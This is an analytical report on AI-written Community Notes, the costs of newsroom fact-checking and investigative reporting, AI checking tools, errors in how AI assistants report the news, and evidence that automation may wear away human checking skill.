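The helpfulness score measures whether people with different views approve of a note, so a false note can pass if both sides share a misconception, and a true note can fail if one side refuses to accept a correction.

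The direct evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Notes on health can draw on good official sources, so the result may not hold for notes on disputed war videos.

Raters' preference for AI notes doesn't show that those notes are more accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who gave reasons for their ratings praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and neutral language. But among ratings below "helpful", they called AI notes incorrect 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review described an AI note that falsely dated a recent MSNBC clip of a protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread.

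A note can also be true and still fail for a good reason. The most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. On posts with both kinds of note, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those for human notes. One AI note in R Street Institute's sample would have passed a test of factual accuracy alone, because it correctly identified where a meme character came from, but it missed that the post was a joke.

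The Community Writer learns from past ratings, so it may get better at winning approval without getting more accurate. X could test this by having experts check random samples of published AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them. If the true accuracies were 97% and 95%, about 1,500 notes of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking all 3,000 notes would cost about $22,500 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators.

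### How far notes rest on professional fact-checks

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, sorted the links in 664,000 English-language notes by type of source. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check, including 7% of those that X rated helpful and 1% of those it rated not helpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check as other notes.

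Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good notes can't be produced independently of professional fact-checking, but their figures don't establish this, since 93% of helpful notes didn't link to a fact-check. Some of those notes may have relied on fact-checks indirectly, for example through a news story, while some writers who did link to a fact-check could have used the original documents instead. The dependence is probably greatest for complicated claims, which take more research than most volunteers will do for one short note.

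AI writers seem to use fact-checks more than people do. In Li and Bakker's study, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes, which most often cited other posts on X. R Street Institute also found that AI writers commonly cited Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check. A platform that replaces paid fact-checkers with notes, as Meta did in the United States, may therefore still benefit from fact-checking organisations it no longer funds.

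Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community systems could cover claims they had no time to check themselves. They also described the notes as uneven in quality, open to bias and slow to appear.

### Whether human writers are leaving

Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator in May 2026, found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes published in the first three weeks of that month, and described them as replacing human writers. X may run some of the eight, since the Community Writer uses several accounts. R Street Institute concluded that AI was not replacing human writers. People continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes a month to more than 8,000.

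The two findings are compatible, because people can write as many notes as before and still have fewer published. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes published per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, when people wrote all of them, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of published notes in September 2026, everyone else supplied 0.48 × 186 ≈ 89 for every 100 that people had supplied a year earlier. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so under that assumption the number of published human notes had fallen by at least 11%.

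Volunteers were already leaving before AI writers arrived. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024. The share of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator.

Grok may have contributed to the decline by answering questions that users would otherwise have taken to Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before X introduced the chatbot to predict what would have happened without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than predicted. Three months is a short period to project a trend from, and something else may have changed at the same time.

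AI writers could lead X to publish fewer notes written by people, who might then give up. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested how publication affects new writers by comparing those whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The notes should be about equally good, so any difference in what the writers did next is probably due to publication. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range, from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, includes both no effect and a large one. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so many people kept contributing even when nobody outside the programme could see their work.

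Averages may also hide the departures that matter most. In 2024, the most active 1% of writers produced almost a third of published notes, so losing a few hundred of them could do more damage than losing thousands of occasional contributors.

X requires people to build a record of good ratings before they can write notes, so human writers are also raters. AI can draft notes in their place, but it can't replace their ratings. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues studied whether people keep writing, but whether they keep rating matters more for AI notes. With 30 ratings, a note that scores 0.52 before the adjustment for few ratings ends up at 0.40, the minimum for publication under X's main model. If a fifth of those raters left, the note would score 0.38 and fall below that minimum.

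## Newsrooms: what checking costs before publication

Newsrooms try to catch mistakes before publication, while fact-checkers and Community Notes contributors correct claims that people have already seen. Before a newsroom can check a story, reporters have to gather the facts. Language models can make checking much cheaper, but they help less with gathering, which often depends on interviews and unpublished records.

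### Gathering facts and checking them

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh et al., 2018) describes two ways of checking a draft. In the magazine model, a checker who had no part in the story goes through it line by line, compares each claim with the reporter's sources and sometimes calls people again. In the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for the facts, editors question whatever looks doubtful, and copy editors may confirm names and figures. Of the science outlets surveyed, 34% gave the work to dedicated checkers and 15% to copy editors. The rest mostly left it to reporters and editors.

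*Discover* magazine allowed three to four hours to check a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. Checkers earned an average of $27.76 to $34.27 an hour, so 25 hours of checking cost about $690 to $860. That is close to the $800 Facebook paid for an American fact-check.

Suppose the feature contains 200 checkable statements and checking each with a model costs 18 cents, as it did with the AI agent in Huang and colleagues' study. The total would be $36, a saving of about 95%. The actual saving would be smaller, because a person would still have to make the phone calls and look into whatever the model flagged.

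### One investigation from start to finish

In June 2016 the American non-profit magazine *Mother Jones* published a 35,000-word account of life inside a private prison in Louisiana. The reporter, Shane Bauer, had applied for a job as a guard under his own name and worked there for four months. The magazine then spent 14 more months on reporting and fact-checking, according to Mother Jones' *Why We Sent a Reporter to Work as a Private Prison Guard* (2016). More than a dozen other staff members worked on the project, which also included video production and legal review. Bauer calls the fact-checking "extensive and exhaustive" in Nieman Storyboard's *Shane Bauer and “My Four Months as a Private Prison Guard”*.

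Mother Jones (2016) put the cost at roughly $350,000, counting only the largest blocks of staff time. It did not say how much of that went on checking. As a rough estimate, *Discover*'s allowance of 25 hours per 3,100 words would give the story about 280 hours of checking, or $7,800 to $9,700 in pay, which is less than 3% of the total. If such a sensitive story took five times as long to check, the share would still be 11% to 14%.

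On the lower estimate, a model that cut the cost of checking by 90% would save at most about $8,700, while cutting all other costs by 5% would save about $17,000. Models may therefore save more money on investigations by helping reporters search records than by checking drafts.

Legal costs can be much larger than either saving. After *Mother Jones* won a lawsuit brought by a billionaire political donor, readers gave the magazine $260,000 in 2015 towards its legal bills.

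A smaller project has a more detailed budget. Vo (2022), in *Quantifying the I-Team opportunity gap*, lists the costs of an investigation that took half of each working week for a year:

- Stipend: $20,000
- One reporting trip: $1,104.20
- 24 public records requests: $556.20
- A day's access to a legal and news database: about $50
- Notebooks: $29

The total was $21,739.40, excluding the pay of two editors, a researcher, a fact-checker and a publicist. The fact-checker went back and forth with Vo for two weeks. Even two weeks of full-time checking would have cost only about $2,200 to $2,700 at the average rates Borel and colleagues found.

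Other publishers have released totals. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* describes how *The Post and Courier*, a South Carolina newspaper, printed a "What it cost" box with each story in a series on local wrongdoing. The Nation's *This Is Why I Come to Work Every Day* gives the reporting cost of an investigation into deaths in private prisons. The last two investigations in the table come from research by the economist James T. Hamilton.

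| Investigation | Time | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo's investigation | 12 months, half-time | $21,739 | Stipend and expenses |
| *Post and Courier*, first story | – | $38,000 | Staff time, records fees and travel |
| *The Nation*, prison deaths | – | Over $40,000 | Reporting only |
| *Mother Jones*, private prison | Over 18 months | $350,000 | Largest blocks of staff time |
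| *News & Observer*, probation | 6 months | $216,500 | Producing the series |
| *Washington Post*, police shootings | 8 months | $487,000 | Estimated from the paper's pay scale |

These totals still leave out much of what reporters learned earlier. An NPR investigation into Trump appointees with ties to antisemitism took about a week and a half, according to NHPR's *NPR has a small investigative reporting unit* (2025). But the reporter, Tom Dreisbach, already knew the subject from regular reporting, and NPR had built a database of every federal criminal case arising from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A budget covering only that week and a half would greatly understate the story's cost.

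### Why original reporting rarely pays for itself

An investigation costs the same to produce however many people read it. More than a million people read the *Mother Jones* story, so it cost at most 35 cents per reader. With 10,000 readers, it would have cost $35 per reader. Banner advertisements brought in about $5,000, or half a cent per reader.

Another publisher can report the same findings for almost nothing, without spending four months in a prison. In Huang and colleagues' study, a model wrote an article for an average of 1.45 cents. Such models make it easier for competitors to repeat an investigation's findings, but they barely reduce the cost of the investigation itself.

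Much of the benefit also goes to people who never read the story, such as prisoners who are safer because an official read it. Donations can cover some of the gap between cost and income. By late September 2016, 2,129 readers had responded to a *Mother Jones* appeal by pledging $25,159 a month, or about $302,000 a year. That would nearly pay for one such investigation a year, and only about two in every thousand readers of the prison story would need to give.

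### Hamilton's estimate of the benefit

Hamilton tried to put a value on these wider benefits in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). A *Nieman Reports* article based on the book uses the *Washington Post*'s 1998 series on shootings by police in Washington, D.C., as an example.

1. At least nine people worked on the series for about eight months, at an estimated cost of $487,000 in 2013 dollars.
2. The police then tightened their rules on firing at cars and added 100,000 hours of training. Deaths in police shootings fell from 12 in 1998 to four in 1999.
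3. Hamilton valued each of the eight deaths averted at $9.2 million, for a total of $73.6 million.
4. Subtracting $4.195 million for the extra training leaves a net benefit of $69.4 million, or about $143 for each dollar the *Post* spent.

The $9.2 million is the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If a million workers each want $9.20 more to take a one-in-a-million risk of death, the extra pay totals $9.2 million, and one worker is expected to die.

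The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that the series caused the whole fall in deaths. The *Post* had reported that shootings surged when the police hired many inexperienced officers and introduced a new pistol. Some of the decline might have happened anyway as those officers gained experience, and numbers this small vary by chance. It is also hard to tell which story changed a policy. For example, *Mother Jones* and *The Nation* each linked its own prison investigation to the US Justice Department's 2016 decision to stop using private prisons.

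The value placed on a life matters too, and Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, doubts that such figures are reliable. Hamilton also chose a series that won a Pulitzer Prize and led to reform, while many investigations change nothing.

| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Hamilton's estimate | $143 |
| A statistical life is worth half as much | $67 |
| The series prevented two deaths instead of eight | $29 |
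| Both changes | $10 |
| Both changes, and nine equally expensive investigations achieved nothing | $1 |

At Hamilton's value for a life, preventing only about half a death would have covered the cost of the series and the training. The estimate also leaves out injuries and later years, and in 2000 deaths fell to one. The series was probably a good use of money, but $143 is a poor estimate of what the next dollar spent on investigative reporting would achieve.

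Columbia Journalism Review's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017) gives Hamilton's estimate for another series, in which the *News & Observer* of North Carolina found that 580 people on probation had been convicted of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. In the first full year of reforms, the series produced an estimated $287 in benefits for each dollar spent on it, or about $62 million in total. Only 6% of the state's households paid for the printed newspaper. Hamilton calculated that capturing 10% of the benefit would have let the newspaper nearly double its newsroom.

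Just over 1% of the entries in a major American investigative journalism contest between 1979 and 2010 reported that they had led to a new law. Pat Stith, an investigative reporter in North Carolina for almost 36 years, did more than 300 investigations, and about 10% of them led to one. The real gap may be smaller, because contest entries miss laws passed after the deadline. But if experience improves the odds, society loses more each year from a veteran reporter's departure than the benefits of an average investigation.

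### Jobs lost before AI and since

Newsrooms were shrinking long before language models could write a usable article. The number of full-time journalists at American daily newspapers fell by 40% between 2007 and 2014, according to The Nation's *Who Will Fund Investigative Reporting in the Age of Trump?*. Entries to an investigative reporting contest were 34.1% lower in the 2008–09 recession than in the previous two years, according to Reason's *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*. Lost revenue is the obvious explanation for both.

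Magazines' checking departments began to shrink even earlier, in the mid-to-late 1990s, when *Newsweek* replaced its fact-checkers with researchers who also reported (Poynter, 2012). In 2012 critics found factual errors in a *Newsweek* cover story, and many people were surprised to learn that the magazine had no fact-checkers. By 2018, major newspapers including the *New York Times* had cut their copy desks.

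Older technology also reduced the need for checkers. The head of research at a men's magazine told Columbia Journalism Review that checkers in the 1990s shared one computer and went to a bookshop twice a week to look things up. Seven checkers would have nothing to do at the magazine today. The head of research started as a freelance checker, the kind of junior job in which people learn the work.

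A few publications still have large checking departments. *The New Yorker*'s has nearly 30 people, according to an article quoted in beSpacific's *What’s a Fact Anyway*. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team* describes a department at the German magazine *Der Spiegel* where many specialists have doctorates in the subjects they check.

In September 2026 the American newspaper chain McClatchy cut nearly 100 jobs (Corbett, 2026, *Hedge Fund-Owned Publisher Lays Off Local Journalists From Papers Across the US*). The *Fresno Bee* lost seven reporters and an editor, almost 40% of its newsroom (Weaver, 2026, *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs*). The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving nine people (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*).

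AI can eliminate journalists' jobs by doing their work or, as with search summaries, by taking away their readers. In WAN-IFRA's survey, digital advertising supplied 17% of publishers' revenue. If a publisher with that share lost a third of its visits and its digital advertising fell in proportion, its total revenue would fall by about 6%. That could be enough to cause layoffs, but it is much smaller than the losses from the collapse of print advertising. Under the same assumptions, a publisher that depends entirely on digital advertising would lose a third of its revenue.

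McClatchy executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the company's *Sacramento Bee*, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that AI has long been part of the plan. Poor revenue probably explains why the company wanted to cut jobs, and AI may explain why it expected to keep publishing without them. Independent fact-checkers are short of money too. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45.3% reported lower revenue in 2025.

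### AI tools for checking drafts

*Der Spiegel* can't check every article it publishes, even with one of the world's largest checking departments. Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes a tool that the department was testing in late 2024. A checker pastes in an article, and the tool works in four steps:

1. A language model picks out factual statements, such as names, dates and specific claims.
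2. AI agents compare each statement with what the model already knows and with the results of web searches.
3. The tool gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores.
4. A person investigates the flagged statements.

The case study lists speed and accuracy as intended benefits but doesn't measure either. Measuring them would mean recording the hours the tool saves and the errors it misses. Suppose a 3,100-word feature contains 200 statements, ten of them wrong, and a full check takes 25 hours and finds all ten errors. The tool flags 40 statements, including eight of the errors, and a person spends 15 minutes checking each flagged statement. That takes 10 hours, saving $416 to $514 at the rates Borel and colleagues found, but two errors get into print. The full check is worth paying for if each published error costs more than about $210 to $260.

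An error that leads to a lawsuit can cost thousands of times that, so a full check makes sense for a risky investigation. But most of *Der Spiegel*'s unchecked articles would otherwise get no specialist check. For those, the tool would catch eight errors for about $280 to $340 in pay, or roughly $35 to $43 each. The tool is easier to justify as an extra check on routine articles than as a replacement for a full check.

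Bloomberg used AI to summarise articles its journalists had written. The *New York Times* reported that by late March 2025 Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's AI summaries. Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met its standards. If it published 1,000 summaries a day, the other 1% would come to about 900 in three months, far more than it corrected. Corrections undercount human errors too. Borel and colleagues cite a study of ten daily newspapers in which 97% of errors went uncorrected.

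In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers, and had not checked it. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its digital edition and said it would not charge subscribers for it. King Features stopped working with the writer.

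Neither Bloomberg nor the *Sun-Times* gave a cost for its corrections. The reading list went wrong because nobody checked it. Looking up its 15 books at two minutes each would have taken half an hour and cost about $15.

### How AI assistants report the news

An AI assistant can introduce errors when it summarises an article for a reader, even if the newsroom checked the article carefully. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how often this happens. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news on accuracy, sourcing and other standards. The answers were in 14 languages and came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

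EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%, with some answers having both. Including minor faults, 81% had some kind of problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

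The 45% figure covers answers with any significant problem, not just false ones. If it includes all the answers with major accuracy problems, more than half of the answers it counts had no major factual error. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

On the BBC's own assessments, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to the EBU. The models have changed again since 2025, so the 37% figure may no longer apply. Most of the chatbots in the more recent test by Suzgun and colleagues did well, but that test was multiple-choice. Choosing an answer from a list is easier than writing one with correct sources, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the assistants have improved.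 The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat its study regularly, which would give a better comparison.

The judges worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they had no human-written answers for comparison. A rushed journalist would also make mistakes. But the sourcing results still matter to newsrooms that want to use these assistants as checkers, because a person can't quickly confirm an answer whose source is missing or wrong.

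### What happens to the hours saved

Publishers often say that AI will give journalists more time for reporting. The Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA says in *Tool, Not Replacement* that it uses AI to gain time for putting news in context. Some staff are testing programs that draft police stories from press releases and suggest opening lines. The agency doesn't say how many hours these programs save or how staff use that time.

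Newsrooms can use saved hours to do more reporting, handle more articles or cut jobs. *Der Spiegel* hoped its tool would let checkers cover more articles, which would improve accuracy but add no reporting. When announcing layoffs, McClatchy's vice president of local news promised to invest in reporting strengthened by "sources, investigation, verification, context and judgement". That promise would be very hard to keep at the *Idaho Statesman* with its remaining staff.

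Suppose each of the newspaper's 18 reporters worked 40 hours a week and spent half of that time gathering facts, for a total of 360 hours. The remaining eight could spend at most 320 hours gathering facts, even if AI took over all their other work. If AI saved each of them a more realistic five hours a week, and they used that time to gather facts, the total would be 200 hours, or 44% less than before.

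The newspaper has also lost most of its capacity to check what those reporters write. Newspapers rely on editors to catch doubtful claims, and the *Statesman* has only one left. A model could do some of the editors' routine checking, but somebody would need time to look into what it flagged.

In Washington State, McClatchy cut the reporter who covered city hall and local schools in Tacoma, and the only Spanish-speaking reporter at the *Tri-City Herald*. A model can translate a Spanish document, but it is a poor substitute for a reporter whom Spanish-speaking residents know and trust.

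Publishers could test whether AI frees time for reporting by counting records requests, interviews and public meetings attended before and after they introduce it. Hamilton found that records requests from local newspapers to 14 federal agencies had fallen by nearly half before language models arrived. If AI is freeing reporters' time, those numbers should rise, at least at newspapers that keep their staff.

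## Whether automation wears away the skill of checking

Editors have usually learned to spot doubtful claims by checking ordinary stories. If software takes over that checking, future editors will have to learn some other way.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, described the same problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Once a machine runs the process, the operator's job is to watch it and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires the skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried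 that their successors would lack that experience. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes a related warning that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones.

Applied to verification, the argument has five premises:

1. People learn to judge information by working through routine cases.
2. Models take over the routine cases first.
3. Skill that people neither use nor pass on declines.
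4. Somebody will still need that skill to oversee the models.
5. Nobody who profits from automation has a reason to pay for keeping it.

The need for oversight and the lack of anyone to pay for it matter here only if the first three premises hold. Researchers call the loss of skill to machines *deskilling*, a word that covers three kinds of loss. An expert who stops checking may get worse at it, but may recover with practice. Newcomers may never learn to check, which takes years to put right. An organisation that dissolves a team may lose knowledge that no remaining employee has.

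### What routine cases teach

Some of the best measurements of how practice builds judgement come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trainees got better at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after about 140 supervised examinations. In that study, trainees needed 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate. In another study, trainees stopped improving after the first 300. Trainees do therefore learn from routine cases, but later cases may add little.

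Nobody seems to have published a similar learning curve for fact-checkers or moderators. The 300-case figure probably doesn't apply to them, but if it did, a moderator working at the pace of Facebook's reviewers in Phoenix would reach it within a day, while a fact-checker who finished 144 checks a year would need about two years.

Practice also teaches more when people find out whether they were right. In Phoenix, auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of each reviewer's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions. A reviewer who was wrong 5% of the time would make about 75 mistakes a week but learn of only about three. Fact-checkers get far more feedback, because editors and colleagues question a draft before it appears. The premise is therefore plausible for fact-checking and doubtful for fast, repetitive moderation.

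### Which cases models take first

Models tend to handle the easy cases. Fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine who took part in *From Trust to Truth* (2025) reported that AI tools did well on cases that would have taken a person little effort anyway. The paper adds that difficult cases, where people wanted help, were almost impossible for the tools. For example, image verification worked reasonably well with the original picture but much worse with a screenshot. Newer models can handle harder cases, but a system that escalates the model's low-confidence cases will still leave people with the hardest ones.

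Some automated checking takes no practice away from human checkers, such as when *Der Spiegel* runs its tool on articles that its checkers had no time to read.

Taking away easy cases also makes people look less skilled than they are. Suppose a moderator reviews 900 easy posts and gets 1% wrong, and 100 hard posts and gets 20% wrong. That is 29 mistakes in 1,000 posts, or 2.9%. If a model handles all the easy posts, the same moderator's error rate rises to 20% without any loss of skill. To find out whether its moderators are getting worse, a company has to test them on the same mix of cases each time.

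### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. According to the summary in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

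Known differences between the patients don't explain the fall. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so detection should have risen. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it didn't report how long they spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload may have caused some of the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, which suggests that most of the growths the doctors missed were less dangerous.

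Between November 2021 and June 2025, Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
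| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. It may also be that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on software that didn't help them. The Norwegian data are also compatible with a moderate loss among experienced doctors, from 28.3% to about 23%.

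*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for studies of doctors' performance after exposure to AI and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In medicine, the claim that experts lose skill therefore rests on one study, whose result has another plausible explanation.

A moderator who watches videos while software highlights suspicious frames does work similar to that of these doctors, so a temporary loss of vigilance seems likely there too. Fact-checking is less similar, because much of it is finding documents and people rather than noticing something on a screen. Neither study followed doctors through years of routine use, which is what checkers will face if the tools stay in use.

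### Newcomers who learn with AI

In the strongest experiment on newcomers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant able to write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on a 27-point quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Its largest deficit was in debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill a person needs to supervise a model that writes code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and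 had to fix them themselves, and the researchers think this is how they learned more.

How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had it. Twelve participants let it write the code or repeatedly fix their mistakes, and they averaged about 33%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or used it to work out the concepts, and they averaged about 70%, at least as well as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the second twelve may already have been more eager to learn.

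Critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) point out that the experiment measured how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. But learning something new is the relevant case for the erosion argument. A more serious limit is that participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what either group would remember a month later.

Other trials have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. The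 gains in the first trial were mainly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses in the others were mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

This is a bad sign for newcomers to verification, because most checking tools supply a verdict, which is equivalent to a solution. Newcomers are also less able than programmers to learn from their own mistakes, because a faulty program usually stops working, while a faulty fact-check can stay online for years without anyone noticing. A tool might do less damage if it showed the evidence first and gave its verdict only after the learner had committed to one, though nobody has tested this on trainee fact-checkers.

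Employers may find it hard to make people practise without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

### The nearest study of checkers

No published study seems to have measured the unaided skill of professional fact-checkers or paid moderators before and after they started using AI. The closest is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which tested 67 members of the public in Britain and the United States over four weeks.

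There were three sessions, two weeks apart, and each had three steps:

1. Participants looked at four news headlines with pictures and decided whether each was real or fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without help.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But as participants got used to its help, they became worse at spotting fakes on their own. Their accuracy on new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline was on fake items.

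The lasting effect was smaller. Accuracy at the start of the session, before people talked to the chatbot, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions and that tiredness or short-term dependence explains some of the 15.3-point fall. As in the colonoscopy studies, people did worst while they were using the AI.

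The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom could also have lowered the scores. Harder items in the last session could have done so too, since the researchers divided only 49 items among the three sessions. The experiment does show fairly well that a month of correct answers from a chatbot taught people nothing measurable about spotting fakes. Many didn't realise this, and 18 of the 67 went from being sceptical to believing that the AI was teaching them.

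The results may not apply to professionals, who make thousands of judgements and have reputations to protect. Platforms could test this quite easily by randomly assigning some reviewers to keep working without AI, having everyone judge the same new posts unaided every few months, and comparing the scores.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. People who over-rely may still have the skill to catch the mistake, but they don't use it. Over-reliance may also wear away that skill, because someone who approves a verdict without examining it gets no practice from the case.

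Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims using either a search engine or a model's explanations. When the explanation was wrong, people relied on it too much. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which content moderators' judgements came to match an algorithm's suggestions closely.

In the largest experiment, 2,784 people reviewed data that an AI had extracted from emissions tables. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those with a negative view wrongly changed more correct answers but were still more accurate overall. Paying people for accuracy didn't help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort. A platform will therefore get more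 agreement if people can accept the model's answer with one click but must fill in a form to disagree.

In a small test described in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists also missed AI errors when they used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. Nine of the 14 errors that remained in the scripts when filming began came from the AI. One script had a character offer to train "my own railings". When asked about the phrase, the journalist said, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The count covers only the errors that remained, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's mistakes the journalists caught.

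Relying too much on a model can cancel much of the benefit of having people review its flags. In the Zefr example, reviewers who examined all of the roughly 960 videos that Gemini-2.0-Flash had flagged would leave about 44 errors, including four false alarms. If they approved half of the flags without looking, they would leave about 107 errors, including about 79 false alarms, and would still cost $624.

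Good design can reduce the problem. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen. People consistently named this evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people clicked on links to sources on other websites only 22% to 28% of the time. But participants in the 2026 study had up to five minutes for each of eight claims, whereas the reviewer in Phoenix spent less than 30 seconds on a post.

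### Whether employers still hire beginners

Newcomers can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. The first version, from August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment among the exposed group since generative AI came into wide use. The November version found a 16% relative decline, mostly in occupations where AI replaces tasks instead of helping people do them.

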